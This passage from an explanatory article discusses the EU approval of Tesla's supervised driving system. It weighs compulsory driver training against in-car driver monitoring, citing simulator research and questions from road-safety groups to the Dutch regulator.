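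By late November, 12 of the 27 EU countries had endorsed the system, three short of the number Tesla needed (Prior, 2026, *Tesla Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). The member states may vote on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organization in Brussels.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence of its effect on drivers |
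|---|---|---|
| Free information about limits and responsibilities | In force under the UN regulation | UNECE can't guarantee that drivers read or understand it |
| Ban on misleading descriptions | In force under the UN regulation | Emphasis changed expectations in the experiment with invented names |
| Monitoring of eyes and hands | In force under the UN regulation | Drivers respond to reminders, but some learn to work around them |
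| Tesla's tutorial and quiz | Required by Tesla before first use in Europe | Not covered by the eight studies in Tesla's evidence |
| The name Tesla Assisted Driving | Approved by RDW in November 2026 | Only indirect, from the experiment with invented names |

### Train the driver or change the car?

Supporters of compulsory training can point to large effects from short lessons. The RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020) describes a simulator study of conditional automation (Level 3) by researchers at the University of Nottingham. One group of drivers spent 15 minutes on a presentation that taught them CHAT (check, assess, takeover), a routine for taking over from the car. The other group spent the time reading an operating manual.

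When the car asked them to take control, drivers who had learned the routine took an average of 7.3 seconds to look at the road, compared with 21 seconds for those who had read the manual. During the takeover, 90% of the first group noticed a car following too closely behind, compared with 24% of the second. These are big differences for 15 minutes of training. But the car told both groups when to act, so the study is weak evidence that training would help when a Level 2 system fails without warning.

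Compulsory training would also be hard to deliver. The foundation's director, Steve Gooding, pointed out that Britain has about 40 million licence holders who don't expect to take another driving test. Adding automation to the test would reach only new drivers, and the instructors Kim and colleagues interviewed thought beginners should master basic driving first. Gooding suggested that cars could coach their drivers instead. A compulsory lesson before activation, like Tesla's, also reaches experienced drivers, though someone who borrows a car may miss the lesson because the owner has already completed it.

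The case for putting the duty on carmakers is that a well-designed car protects even drivers who have forgotten the lesson or never had it. An approval authority can test a monitoring camera, but not whether everyone who might drive the car remembers the lesson. However, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, monitoring can reduce but not eliminate the decline in supervision that comes with more capable systems.

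Evidence about the monitoring is also incomplete. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked RDW to publish evidence on how well Tesla's monitoring works and how hands-off driving affects reaction times. It also asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely too much on the system over weeks or months. Regulators in the Netherlands and the Nordic countries raised the concern that drivers may find ways around Tesla's safeguards against phone use, according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*.

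Monitoring deserves priority because the drivers in the Mountain View, Key Largo and Tempe crashes weren't watching the road, and more knowledge would probably not have made them look up. But monitoring can do little for a driver who is watching and wrongly expects the car to brake. That driver needs to know about the car's limits, and a compulsory tutorial is an easy place to teach them. Tesla could add a third question to its quiz, such as whether the car will always stop for a stationary vehicle.

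Regulators could also test whether such a lesson works. RDW already requires monthly reports on Tesla's system. Tesla could give a randomly chosen half of new users an extra lesson on one failure mode, then track for a year how early each group slows down or takes over in that situation. Even a fraction of the 40,000 Dutch cars would provide far more drivers than any of the training experiments had, and the results would come from ordinary roads after months of mostly faultless driving.
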